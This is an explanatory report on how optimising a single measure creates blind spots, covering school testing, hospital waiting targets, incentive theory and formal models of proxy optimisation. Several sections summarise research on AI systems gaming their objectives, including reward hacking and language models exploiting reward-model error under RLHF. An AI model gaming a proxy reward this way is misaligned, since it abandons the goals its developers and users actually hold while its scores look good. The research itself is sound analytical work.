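# Blind spots created by optimising a single measured quantity in complex systems

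## What is a blind spot in measurement?

A blind spot in measurement is a loss that doesn't show up in the measure people use to guide their decisions. Governments, companies and research fields often judge their performance by a single number, such as tonnes produced, minutes watched or exam marks. A single number makes a large organisation easier to run and to compare with others, but it also leaves things out. If people work hard enough to raise the number, whatever it leaves out can decline while every report shows progress. Economists, sociologists, educationists and, more recently, computer scientists have written about this problem, often as Goodhart's law.

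School testing is an everyday example. In 1996 the Chicago public school district attached consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam it had given for years. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score in reading and maths to move up. Schools where fewer than 15 percent of pupils met national norms in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, followed individual pupils through the change and found that scores rose sharply. By 2000, according to Jacob's Education Next article *High Stakes in Chicago*, maths scores were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than earlier trends predicted, roughly a quarter of the gap between one grade and the next, and reading scores were about 0.2 higher. There was no such rise in comparable Midwestern cities.

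A *measure* is a quantity that someone records as a sign of how well something is going, and the Iowa score had been one for years. It became a *target* when people began to earn rewards, or escape penalties, by raising it. It was also a *proxy*, a measure that people pursue in place of the value it stands for. The *true value* is everything the people concerned care about, whether or not anyone can measure it. For a Chicago parent, it presumably included reading, arithmetic, science, curiosity and a child who still wanted to go to school. Science was therefore an *omitted good*, a part of the true value that the measure left out.

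*Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how widely a system searches for ways to raise its target. In Chicago, the threat of dismissal increased this pressure. *Over-optimisation* means raising a proxy past the point where the true value begins to fall.

### Gaming, decoupling and omission

Once a measure becomes a target it can fail in three ways, which writers on the subject often run together.

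*Gaming* means falsifying the number or raising it without improving what it is meant to measure. In Chicago, weak pupils lowered a school's result, and after 1996 the share of pupils in special education, many of whose scores did not count, rose substantially. Schools also held back more pupils in grades that the promotion rule did not cover, which gave those pupils an extra year before the test that mattered. Classroom cheating increased too, but it explains only a very small part of the gains. In an earlier experiment in Texarkana, contractors who were paid according to each pupil's improvement on an achievement test went further and taught the answers to items on it. The psychologist Donald Campbell (2011) recounts in a paper from the 1970s that they defended themselves by pointing out that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test.

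*Decoupling* occurs when a number stops tracking what it once tracked, which can happen without cheating. Chicago pupils also sat a state exam that carried no penalties under the new policy. Their scores on it had been rising before 1996 and mostly continued on the same trend, without the jump seen on the Iowa test. Jacob found that the share of correct answers on the Iowa maths test rose by 3.9 percentage points for basic skills, such as computation, and by 1.7 points for complex ones, such as estimation and word problems. In reading, the largest gains came at the end of the test, which suggests that pupils who used to give up had started to persevere.

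So a rise in the Iowa score was weaker evidence of general skill than it had once been. It is hard to determine how much weaker, because the two exams differed in content and pupils may have stopped trying on the one that no longer counted. In Education Next, Jacob also argues against dismissing gains just because they don't carry over to another exam, since a child who has learned to add fractions has learned something.

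In *omission*, a number can stay accurate while something it doesn't count declines. Chicago is a mild example, because scores still rose in science and social studies, which the new policy left out. But gains in maths and reading were two to four times as large. The weakest pupils did slightly better than their classmates in maths and reading and clearly worse in science and social studies, which suggests that schools had moved teaching time to the subjects covered by the policy. Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 economic theory would roughly predict this, since it shows that strong incentives draw effort towards the parts of a job that are easiest to observe.

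In 2010 the government in England introduced the English Baccalaureate (EBacc), which measures how many pupils in a school take English, maths, science, a language and a humanities subject in their exams at 16. The Curriculum and Assessment Review (2025) reports that the share of pupils taking history, which counts towards the EBacc, rose from 31 percent in 2010 to 44 percent in 2024. FFT Education Datalab's *Qualification entry patterns at the end of the EBacc era* (2025) reports that the share taking three or more subjects outside the EBacc fell from 69 percent in 2015 to 34 percent in 2024. The EBacc cannot be the only cause of this fall, because the share of pupils taking a large number of subjects has also been falling since 2017, when the first results from reformed exams came out. Still, the fall did not require anyone to falsify an entry, and the EBacc figure remained an accurate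 measure of how many pupils took the EBacc subjects.

Omission is the main concern here because inspecting the number does little to reveal it. An auditor can find a falsified score, and a second exam can expose a decoupled one, but even the most careful check of an EBacc entry rate will not show that a drama lesson never took place. A blind spot is specific to a measure and the people who use it to make decisions. The loss may be plain in other data, as it was in England, where statisticians were publishing entries for each subject.

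Gaming and decoupling both make omission worse. Gaming uses up effort and produces good news, which gives officials less reason to look elsewhere. Decoupling does its harm less directly. Campbell thought test scores were a fair indicator of general achievement so long as teachers were aiming at general competence. A falling score could then be a sign of trouble in areas the test didn't cover. Once teachers aim at the test, officials lose that warning.

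### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem, Goodhart's law, began as an aside about money. In the early 1970s central banks started to set targets for the quantity of money in the economy to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of adding up cash and deposits) whose relationship with national income had been steadiest. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the oil shock and other disturbances might have explained some of this, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had targeted.

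At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart proposed a law that any regularity found in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The paper, republished as Goodhart (1984) in *Problems of Monetary Management*, dealt with the troubles that followed a change in British monetary policy in 1971. He meant the law as a throwaway line and based it on limited observation, without a deeper theory. His later account adds that the authorities who set a target adapt to it as other people do, which users of the law tend to forget. The authorities want to show that they have met the target, so they may hold back from acting when they notice manipulation.

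The wording most people now quote came later, from another field. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern discussed the audit of British universities, which faced growing national scrutiny of their teaching, research and administration. Adapting a phrase Keith Hoskin had used about accountability the year before, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version doesn't mention statistics or money, and it applies to anything people score.

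Campbell arrived at his law separately, while studying how to evaluate social programmes. He presented a version at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974 and published it as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He was writing about social indicators, which are statistics such as the unemployment rate or the crime rate. Campbell wrote that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the harder others will try to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to damage the social processes it is meant to monitor. He called these two laws, and one of his examples illustrates both. Some American police forces came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could corrupt the indicator by not recording complaints. They could also corrupt justice by offering a captured burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved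 burglaries, probably including some he had not committed.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He came closest to a comparison with two sets of Chicago figures, the vote count and the census. People trusted the census but not the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. His explanation was that jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census to decide anything.

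These laws do not all describe the same failure. Goodhart and Strathern describe decoupling. Campbell's remark about corrupting the indicator is about gaming, and his remark about social processes comes closest to omission. He mentions an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in work. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help. Strathern's sentence does not quite apply here, because the count could have been entirely honest and it remained a good measure of placements. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) likewise distinguishes several ways in which optimising a metric can go wrong, and suggests that wide use may have left the term "Goodhart's law" ambiguous.

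Management writers had seen much of this earlier. In 1956, V. F. Ridgway argued that employees are likely to read even a measure meant purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job, according to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*. Steven Kerr collected cases such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward publication in his 1975 article *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, which he updated as Kerr (1995). Boettger and Greer (1994) disagreed in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, arguing that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once and can have good reason to reward one while hoping for the other.

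An obvious remedy is a *dashboard*, a set of measures that managers read side by side without merging them into one number. Campbell assumed that several imperfect indicators would ease the problem. Ridgway doubted this, and Martin, summarising Ridgway's 1956 paper, notes that it describes harm from multiple and composite measures as well as from single ones.

### What makes a system complex

A thermostat relies on one number and does little harm, because the air in a room does not adapt to the target. In this report, a *complex system* is one whose parts do adapt. A school district is an example, since teachers, pupils and heads all changed what they did once the Iowa score carried penalties.

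A blind spot's effects are also slow to appear. Test results come back within the year, but if a school moves a pupil into special education to protect its average and the placement does not suit the pupil, the damage might take a decade to show. The loss may also persist after the target that caused it is removed. The British government has announced that it will remove the EBacc, and Tes' *Only 7% of heads will spend more time on arts post-EBacc* (2025) reports a survey in which hardly any school leaders planned to give creative subjects more time as a result. This is weak evidence, because the survey covered only intentions and the heads may have had other constraints in mind, but it does not suggest a quick recovery.

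Finally, the losses fall on people other than those who set the target. A poor placement harms the pupil rather than the official who wrote the probation rule. Phil Tinline, in The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization*, defines optimisation as maximising or minimising a given number, and complains that optimisers can dismiss whatever lies outside the objective as an "externality", the economist's word for a cost that falls on a third party.

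### Agency, information and coordination

Almost anything can be an omitted good, but three kinds deserve separate attention because they are unusually easy to lose without noticing.

*Agency* is people's ability to form their own aims and act on them, including the ability to refuse. The final report of England's curriculum review, as quoted by The Independent, found that the EBacc had "to some degree unnecessarily constrained students' choices". In *New curriculum to give young people the skills for life and work*, the government gave the same reason for dropping the measure. The EBacc entry rate does not show this constraint, because it counts a pupil who wanted to study history the same as one whose school offered nothing else in that slot.

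*Information* is the accuracy, variety and flow of what people in a system know. Kerr lists firms that hope their staff will bring up bad news early but reward them for reporting good news, whether or not it is true. As a result, managers receive more favourable reports but know less about their own company.

*Coordination* is the ability of people or organisations to reach outcomes that none could reach alone. Kerr's example is a college basketball player who passes to a better-placed teammate instead of shooting. The pass helps the team win but hurts his own scoring statistics, which makes professional teams less likely to draft him.

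Losses of this sort may have occurred on a far larger scale than a school or a basketball team, and most of the debate is about three cases. Central planners, above all in the Soviet Union, set output targets for factories and judged managers by whether they met them. Social media companies rank what people see largely by *engagement*, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent. This favours *revealed preferences*, what people's behaviour suggests they want, over *stated preferences*, what people say they want when asked. Companies that develop artificial intelligence compete on *capability*, what an AI system can do as estimated from its performance on tests.

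## Why does maximising one quantity drain what it leaves out?

When a target covers only part of a job, people can improve the measured result by taking time from the rest, as Chicago schools seem to have done with science. Two small mathematical models address how far this draining will go and whether the gain might be worth the loss. One comes from artificial intelligence research, and the other, older model comes from the economics of pay.

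### A model of an incomplete goal

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagined a designer who wants a powerful robot to improve the world but cannot list everything that matters. The philosopher Sven Neth, who later reworked the model in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that it applies just as well to a school that cares about education and measures test scores.

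The model represents the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. A city might have one number for the happiness of its residents and another for the beauty of its streets. The true value rises whenever any feature rises and the others stay the same. The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. Changes in the remaining features, called the omitted goods, don't affect it.

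Two limits determine which states the robot can bring about. The first is a limit on total cost. Raising any feature adds to the cost, which leaves less room to raise the others. The second is a lower bound on each feature. If s is a state, c(s) its cost and b_i the lower bound of feature i, the robot can bring about any state where c(s) ≤ 0 and s_i ≥ b_i for every i. Setting the cost limit at zero is only a convention. The robot changes the world bit by bit, by any route, until the proxy is as high as these limits allow.

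Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if this process settles down, it settles at a state where every omitted good is at its lower bound.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the process had settled while one omitted good was still above its lower bound. The robot could reduce that good slightly without changing the proxy, which would lower the cost and leave some room under the limit. It could then use that room to raise a feature that the proxy does include, so the proxy was not at its maximum. The process can therefore settle only when every omitted good is at its lower bound.

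The proof does not use the true value. The robot would drain a trivial feature as thoroughly as a valuable one, so the theorem does not show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves say that the result "may not even be suboptimal", and Neth gives an example where it is optimal. Suppose there are two features, x and y, with x + y ≤ 5 and neither below zero. The true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Maximising y pushes x down to zero, but it also maximises the true value, because a unit of y takes up as much of the limit as a unit of x and is worth twice as much.

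The theorem also covers a measure that people don't value at all and chose only because it had been correlated with something they do value. If the two compete for the same resources, maximising the measure drains the thing they wanted, and the correlation disappears. This is at least one way to produce the breakdown that Goodhart noticed in monetary statistics.

### A worked example

Neth's main example uses two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Each extra unit of a feature doubles the resources that feature uses, so pushing either one very high takes a lot of resources. The true value is highest when the resources are split evenly, with 2^x = 2^y = 10. Both features are then about 3.32, and the true value is about 6.64.

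Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the city's planners maximise happiness alone. By the theorem, beauty ends at zero. It still uses 1 of the 20 available units, because 2^0 = 1. That leaves 19 units for happiness, x, so 2^x = 19 and x is about 4.25. The true value is also about 4.25.

The table shows a city that starts with both features at 3, assuming the planners cut beauty only when they cannot raise happiness any other way.

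| Happiness (measured) | Beauty (not measured) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The first step raises happiness without reducing beauty, because the city was using only 16 of its 20 units of cost. After that, every increase in happiness reduces beauty, and each unit of beauty lost yields less happiness than the one before. The last step raises happiness by less than 2 percent and removes a whole unit of beauty. Planners who look only at the happiness column see progress in every row, and they can't work out beauty from it, since a happiness score of 4 is compatible with any level of beauty from 0 to 2.

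A poorer city that starts with happiness and beauty both at 2 has a true value of 4. Maximising happiness takes it to the same final state, worth 4.25, so the policy is slightly better than doing nothing. But if the planners followed the same rule of cutting beauty only when they had to, the city would have passed through a state with happiness at 4 and beauty at 2, worth 6. Comparing the city only before and after would show the gain of 0.25 but miss the earlier gain of 2, most of which the planners then lost.

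Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in an example about a website that recommends content. The site's true value is the sum of four features, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The site begins with a chronological or random feed, which gives it high diversity and well-being, and its designers then optimise for a proxy made up of revenue and engagement quality. The true value rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. The same eventually happened with every other pair of features they tried as the proxy. The numbers are invented, so the example illustrates the theory but is not evidence about any real website.

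### When does the draining do harm?

Showing that this draining causes harm requires an assumption about how much the omitted goods matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a condition that Neth calls Compactness. A set of states is compact if it includes its own edges and does not extend forever in any direction. The condition says that, for any level of true value, however low, the states that stay within the resource limit and are worth at least that much form a compact set. Loosely, if people change the world far enough in any direction, the result either exceeds the resource limit or is bad. Diminishing returns help to produce this pattern, because each extra unit of a feature then adds less value for the resources it uses.

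Under this condition, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value down to any given level, provided an omitted good can fall far enough. The city example shows why. Suppose beauty could fall to −10 instead of stopping at zero. Even if beauty used no resources, happiness could not rise above about 4.32, since 2^4.32 is roughly 20. The small gain in happiness cannot make up for the loss of beauty, so the true value ends near −5.68.

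One of Neth's two objections to Compactness is that it is too weak, because its result depends heavily on the proviso about how far an omitted good can fall. The original example satisfies Compactness, but the poorer city still gains because its beauty cannot go below zero. Compactness therefore shows that maximising the proxy would be ruinous if things could get bad enough, but doesn't establish whether they can.

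The other objection is that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes any true value that has a worst possible level. Every feasible state is worth at least that level, including states in which one feature is arbitrarily low, since the condition ignores the lower bounds. The set of feasible states worth at least that much is therefore unbounded, and Compactness fails. Neth illustrates this by passing x + y through an S-shaped curve that maps it to between 0 and 1. Better states still score higher than worse ones, the best state is still the even split, and maximising happiness still drives beauty to zero. Compactness no longer holds, even though only the scale has changed. It is hard to see how the harm could depend on a condition that a change of scale can break.

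The first of Neth's two replacements, *Minimal Balance*, requires at least one omitted good to be above its lower bound in any state where the true value is as high as the limits allow. The city satisfies this condition because beauty is 3.32 in its best state, which is above the lower bound. Together with the theorem, Minimal Balance implies that fully maximising the proxy misses the best attainable state. It does not imply that people end up worse off than they began, since the poorer city also satisfies it and does not end up worse off.

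*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted good is above its lower bound today and every attainable state in which that good hits its lower bound is worse than today. When it holds, fully maximising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In the example, the best state without any beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for the city that starts at 6 and fails for the one that starts at 4.

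Neth also imagines an academic department that counts publications. Counting may help at first, but researchers have limited time and soon flood journals with variations on the same paper. Actual Balance holds in this case if the department's papers now have some significance and no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing that significance.

Both conditions place weaker requirements on the true value than Compactness does. Minimal Balance requires only that a best attainable state exists. Actual Balance requires a ranking of states from better to worse, which can have gaps. This partly answers a referee who doubted, in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), that human preferences can be reduced to a single number.

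Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. By the theorem, the omitted good will reach its lower bound, and the condition is that any such state is worse than today. Its merit is that people can argue about whether it is true in a particular case without knowing the shape of a value function. They need only ask whether the highest possible score, with none of a certain good left, would be better or worse than what they have now. Most parents could answer that about a school with excellent maths results and no science.

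### What the results assume

The theorem describes only where the process ends. As Neth stresses, without further assumptions about the route, the model does not determine how quickly an omitted good will fall, or whether the true value will rise first. Real organisations rarely push a target to its limit. Chicago's science scores kept rising instead of falling towards a lower bound.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also links the damage to how hard the system optimises. In the paper's model, an agent that behaves at random does little damage because it lacks the competence to do more. A very capable agent that pursues a flawed objective causes a catastrophe, but with the right limit on the agent's capability, the same objective produces valuable outcomes.

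The theorem also assumes that increasing any feature uses up resources, so cutting any omitted good always frees some for the proxy. Another NeurIPS referee complained that assumptions of this kind were "doing a lot of work" without much explanation. They do not always hold. Hungry pupils presumably learn less, so a school that aimed only to raise test scores might still serve breakfast, though it would have no reason to make the breakfast pleasant.

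The model also leaves out everything besides the optimiser that changes the world. A school cannot drive a child's curiosity to its lower bound if the child's parents keep encouraging it at home. Neth accepts that a lack of control may protect some omitted goods, but thinks it unwise to rely on this. Outside events can also reduce omitted goods, which makes it harder to tell whether optimising the proxy caused the loss. Measurement error, which the model omits too, creates a separate problem because picking the highest scores tends to favour scores that error has inflated.

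Putting every feature into the measure prevents omission, but the measure can still weigh the features wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, a proxy can depend on everything people care about and still lead to catastrophe when an AI system maximises it. In a simpler example from the paper, one wrong rating is enough. A controller sets two railway switches, which gives four possible outcomes. People rate them 0.9 if both trains go straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. A controller that rates the first three outcomes as people do but rates the crash 1 will choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist and can pass a strict test of agreement with human values, but their proof does not show how often training would produce one.

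### Why weak incentives can be best

Economists had reached a similar conclusion about three decades earlier, while trying to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage. In the standard theory of the time, a worker had one task, and the main argument against a bonus was that it made the worker's income riskier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks that compete for the same attention.

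Suppose a technician divides a ten-hour day between repairing machines, which the firm can count, and teaching colleagues how to prevent breakdowns, which it can't. Each task is worth the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hour of either is worth more than the tenth. Five hours on each gives a total value of √5 + √5, or about 4.47, while ten hours of repairs and no teaching gives √10, or about 3.16.

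Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and, up to that point, do not mind how they divide it. If the technician is paid a fixed salary, the manager can simply ask for five hours of each task. If the firm then starts to pay a bonus for every repair, a technician who responds only to pay will move all ten hours to repairs, even if the bonus is tiny, because the two tasks are equally tiring and only repairs earn anything extra. A larger bonus might lead to longer hours, but the technician would have to spend twenty hours a day on repairs to match the value of the even split.

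A bonus affects both how much people work and what they work on. When an important task can't be measured, the firm can easily lose more from the second effect than it gains from the first. If the tasks are perfect substitutes, meaning that an hour of either is equally burdensome, workers will divide their time only if both tasks pay the same for an extra hour. The firm can't pay for a task it can't observe, so in this case it shouldn't pay a bonus for the measurable one either.

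Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for a contractor who remodels a home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless when those unmeasured qualities are entirely missing, then among contracts in which pay rises in a straight line with measured performance, the best one pays a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality. This holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, so the result doesn't depend on the older argument about risky incomes.

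As in the robot model, the result depends on a trade-off. If two tasks are complements, so that more work on one makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task also helps the unmeasured one, and a stronger bonus makes sense. For example, a technician who repairs more machines may become a better teacher. Firms can also separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find it best to put the easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and the rest into another. This would work for the technician, but it is harder when the two tasks are the quantity and quality of the same work.

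Several facts about real contracts fit the theory. Home remodelling contracts seldom reward punctuality, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial building contracts, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily, often do. Manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality closely. Fast-food franchisees, who profit if their restaurant gains value, typically keep at least 90 percent of their sales, while the managers of very similar company-owned restaurants usually receive no explicit incentive pay. These facts are not a strict test of the theory, because they could have other explanations. For example, Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that homeowners often change their plans during the work, which would make a deadline clause hard to enforce.

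The technician's sudden switch from five hours of teaching to none is also extreme, because most people care about something besides the bonus. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the multitask model to the training of AI systems, using an agent with a fixed amount of effort whose behaviour reflects a mixture of the score it receives and the true value. Suppose the technician gives equal weight to the bonus and the true value. Repairs count towards both and teaching only towards one, so teaching counts half as much. With the same square-root formula, the technician spends eight hours on repairs and two on teaching. The true value is then about 4.24, only 5 percent below its best level.

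Wang and Huang show that effort on the unmeasured task never exceeds the ideal amount and, in cases like this one, falls short of it. Whether it reaches zero depends on how valuable the first few minutes of teaching are. With square roots they are very valuable, so the technician still does some teaching as long as they care about it at all. If those minutes were less valuable, the technician might stop teaching altogether.

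Weak incentives work because the technician is willing to do some teaching without a reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot has no such willingness, because only the proxy connects it to the true value. A smaller reward would not change its behaviour. If the designer halved every proxy score, the same state would still score highest, and the robot would still drain every omitted good to reach it.

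## When does an imperfect measure help, and when does it do harm?

A target can leave out a lot and still do more good than harm. Some of the best evidence comes from English hospitals, where ministers imposed strict limits on waiting times from 2000. Scotland had run much the same health service under the same policies until 1999 and did not copy the English regime, so it serves as a comparison group, which few other targets have.

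### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

The targets covered elective care, meaning planned rather than emergency treatment. By March 2001 no patient was to wait more than 18 months for admission, and the limit fell in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Officials checked progress every month and published each hospital's results. Managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs, and those who met them gained more freedom to run their hospitals. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called the regime "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning.

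Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, found that the share of listed patients who had waited over six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, depending on the data. The proportional fall was largest for waits of over a year, at about 60 percent. The comparison also exposed a blind spot in Scotland's published figures, which showed almost nobody waiting more than a year but left out patients with certain exception codes, such as those who had turned down an admission date. With those patients included, the share waiting more than a year averaged about 12 percent.

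Shorter waits would not have been worth having if care had got worse as a result. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, looked for such harm and mostly did not find it. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days, and the wait that only a tenth of patients exceeded fell by 55 days. Elective admissions rose by 11 percent. Hospitals did not treat fewer emergencies or change how long patients stayed, and the share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell.

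There was also some manipulation. Hospitals could suspend patients from the list or remove them, and neither group counted against the target. For each extra percentage point of a hospital's list that was about to breach the limit, suspensions rose by about 2 percent, removals by about 2.5 percent and admissions by just under 1 percent. Propper and colleagues thought this was either better list management or too small to affect patients overall. But the death rates they used covered only treated patients, and some of the removed patients may never have been treated.

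Bevan and Hood collected worse cases. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under an eight-minute target. Hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside emergency departments until staff could see them within the four hours allowed. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, which is probably an undercount. Death rates would not have revealed this harm. The government never audited the figures systematically, so no one can say how common such cases were.

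The four-hour target for emergency departments shows that a measure can be gamed and still bring real benefit. The target applied throughout England, which left no comparison group, so *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) used the spike in patients leaving just before four hours to estimate how long they would otherwise have waited. The target cut waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected and reduced their mortality by 14 percent. An earlier version of the paper (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) reports that doctors admitted some patients to wards mainly to end the measured wait, which raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 percent. The fall in deaths and the cut in waits both varied with how ill patients were, but the fall in deaths did not vary with how readily doctors admitted them. This suggests that faster treatment, rather than the extra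 admissions, saved the lives.

The target here did not include survival, but survival rose with it because speed is part of good emergency care. In eye clinics, by contrast, new appointments and follow-ups compete for the same slots. The health service was also receiving more money each year, whereas the theorem that an optimiser runs down every feature its target leaves out assumes a fixed limit on resources. Propper and colleagues' results held after adjusting for spending, but they suspect that extra resources made it easier to reorganise. They also suggest that staff already thought long waits were a scandal, and that hospitals had years of notice.

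### Where high scores come from

Hospitals changed what they did in response to a target. A measure can also mislead when people use it only to choose among things that already exist.

Suppose a school district tries many teaching schemes and adopts the one with the highest test score. Each score is M = G + ε, where G is the scheme's true value and ε is the error, which includes everything else that affects the score. Assume that G and ε are independent and that each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

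If a scheme scores 4, its expected true value is 2. G and ε have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the score. When their variances differ, the expected true value is the score multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ε)).

The best of 10 schemes will have an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. The best of 1,000 will average about 4.6 and 2.3. So as the district compares more schemes, it finds a better one on average, although the winning score overstates the scheme's true value by a larger amount.

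The answer changes if very large errors are more common. Statisticians call a distribution *light-tailed* if extreme values become rare very quickly, as in the normal distribution, and *heavy-tailed* if they become rare slowly. Suppose G is distributed as before, but ε is heavy-tailed, so that it is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x². The expected true value of a scheme is then about 1 at a score of 4, about 0.3 at 10 and about 0.03 at 100. One scheme in a hundred has an error above 10, but practically none has a true value that high, so a very high score is almost certainly due to a very large error.

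*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the same contrast in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers train a language model to score well on a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict people's ratings of answers. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that if the reward model's error is light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the best-performing models reach any level of true value. If the error is heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward and be no more useful than the original. It can do this by giving slightly more probability to rare answers with enormous errors, which increases the penalty only slightly. The errors of the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they warn that heavy tails are common elsewhere and could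 appear in future sources of reward.

### No, benign, weak and strong effects

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) sort these possibilities into four outcomes. The paper represents optimisation as keeping only the cases that score above a cut-off m, then raising m. Let G be a case's true value, e(m) the average of G among the cases that remain, and r(m) the correlation between G and the score among those cases. G_max and G_min are the highest and lowest values G can take, which may be infinite.

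| Outcome | Formula as m rises | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | r(m) stays above 0 and e(m) → G_max | The measure stays informative and the true value reaches its maximum |
| Benign | r(m) → 0 and e(m) → G_max | The measure becomes uninformative but the true value still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | e(m) stays below some level l, where l < G_max | The true value never gets near its maximum |
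| Strong | e(m) → G_min | The true value falls to its minimum |

When the error is independent of the true value, the outcome depends largely on the tails of their distributions. If the true value is heavy-tailed and the error is light-tailed, there is no Goodhart effect, because extreme scores come from high true values. If both are light-tailed, the result is the benign outcome. In the first teaching example, the correlation is 0.71 across all schemes and only about 0.27 among those that score above 4, but the average true value still rises with the cut-off. If the true value is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, the result is the weak outcome. If both are heavy-tailed, the result depends on which tail is heavier.

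Independence also limits the damage. The district may waste its effort, but the schemes that clear the cut-off are on average no worse than a random pick, because a scheme with a higher true value is always at least as likely to clear it as one with a lower value.

Selection can do worse than chance only if large errors go with low true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the true value averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, the error has a heavy tail, and the cases with the lowest true value tend to have the largest errors. If the error has the same distribution as in the second teaching example, their formula implies that cases scoring above 20 have an average true value of about 0.0025. This is the strong outcome, but one constructed example does not show that every link between error and true value is so destructive. If the true value and the error are jointly normal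 and the true value varies more than the error, the outcome is benign whatever the correlation between them.

But harmful links are easy to find. In the city where planners maximised happiness and ignored beauty, the gap between the measure and the true value grew by exactly the amount of beauty lost. The English hospitals in most danger of missing their target suspended and removed the most patients from their waiting lists, so their reported waits probably understated the real ones most. They also treated more patients, which helps explain why the target did not fail.

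### Over-optimisation in simulated worlds

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often a proxy helps at first and then does harm. They used small simulated worlds, such as a grid where an agent gains rewards by reaching a corner and loses them by falling off a cliff. For each world, they drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward to make proxies of varying accuracy. They then trained agents on the proxies, with optimisation pressure ranging from slight to nearly complete. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. This shows that over-optimisation is common but not inevitable, though the figure is not an estimate for any real system because the rewards were random.

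In their geometric explanation, an agent's behaviour is a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward rises fastest in a particular direction. The angle between the true reward's direction and the proxy's measures how wrong the proxy is.

Following a proxy can raise the true value at first and then lower it. For example, a walker in a fenced field heads east, where the proxy rises fastest, although the true value rises fastest towards the north-east. Each metre east adds 1 to the proxy and 0.71 to the true value. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs south-south-east and can get further east only by following it. Each metre along the fence adds 0.38 to the proxy and takes 0.38 from the true value. As optimisation continues, an agent runs into more of these boundaries and gains less from each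 stretch, which makes it more likely that a turn will lower the true value.

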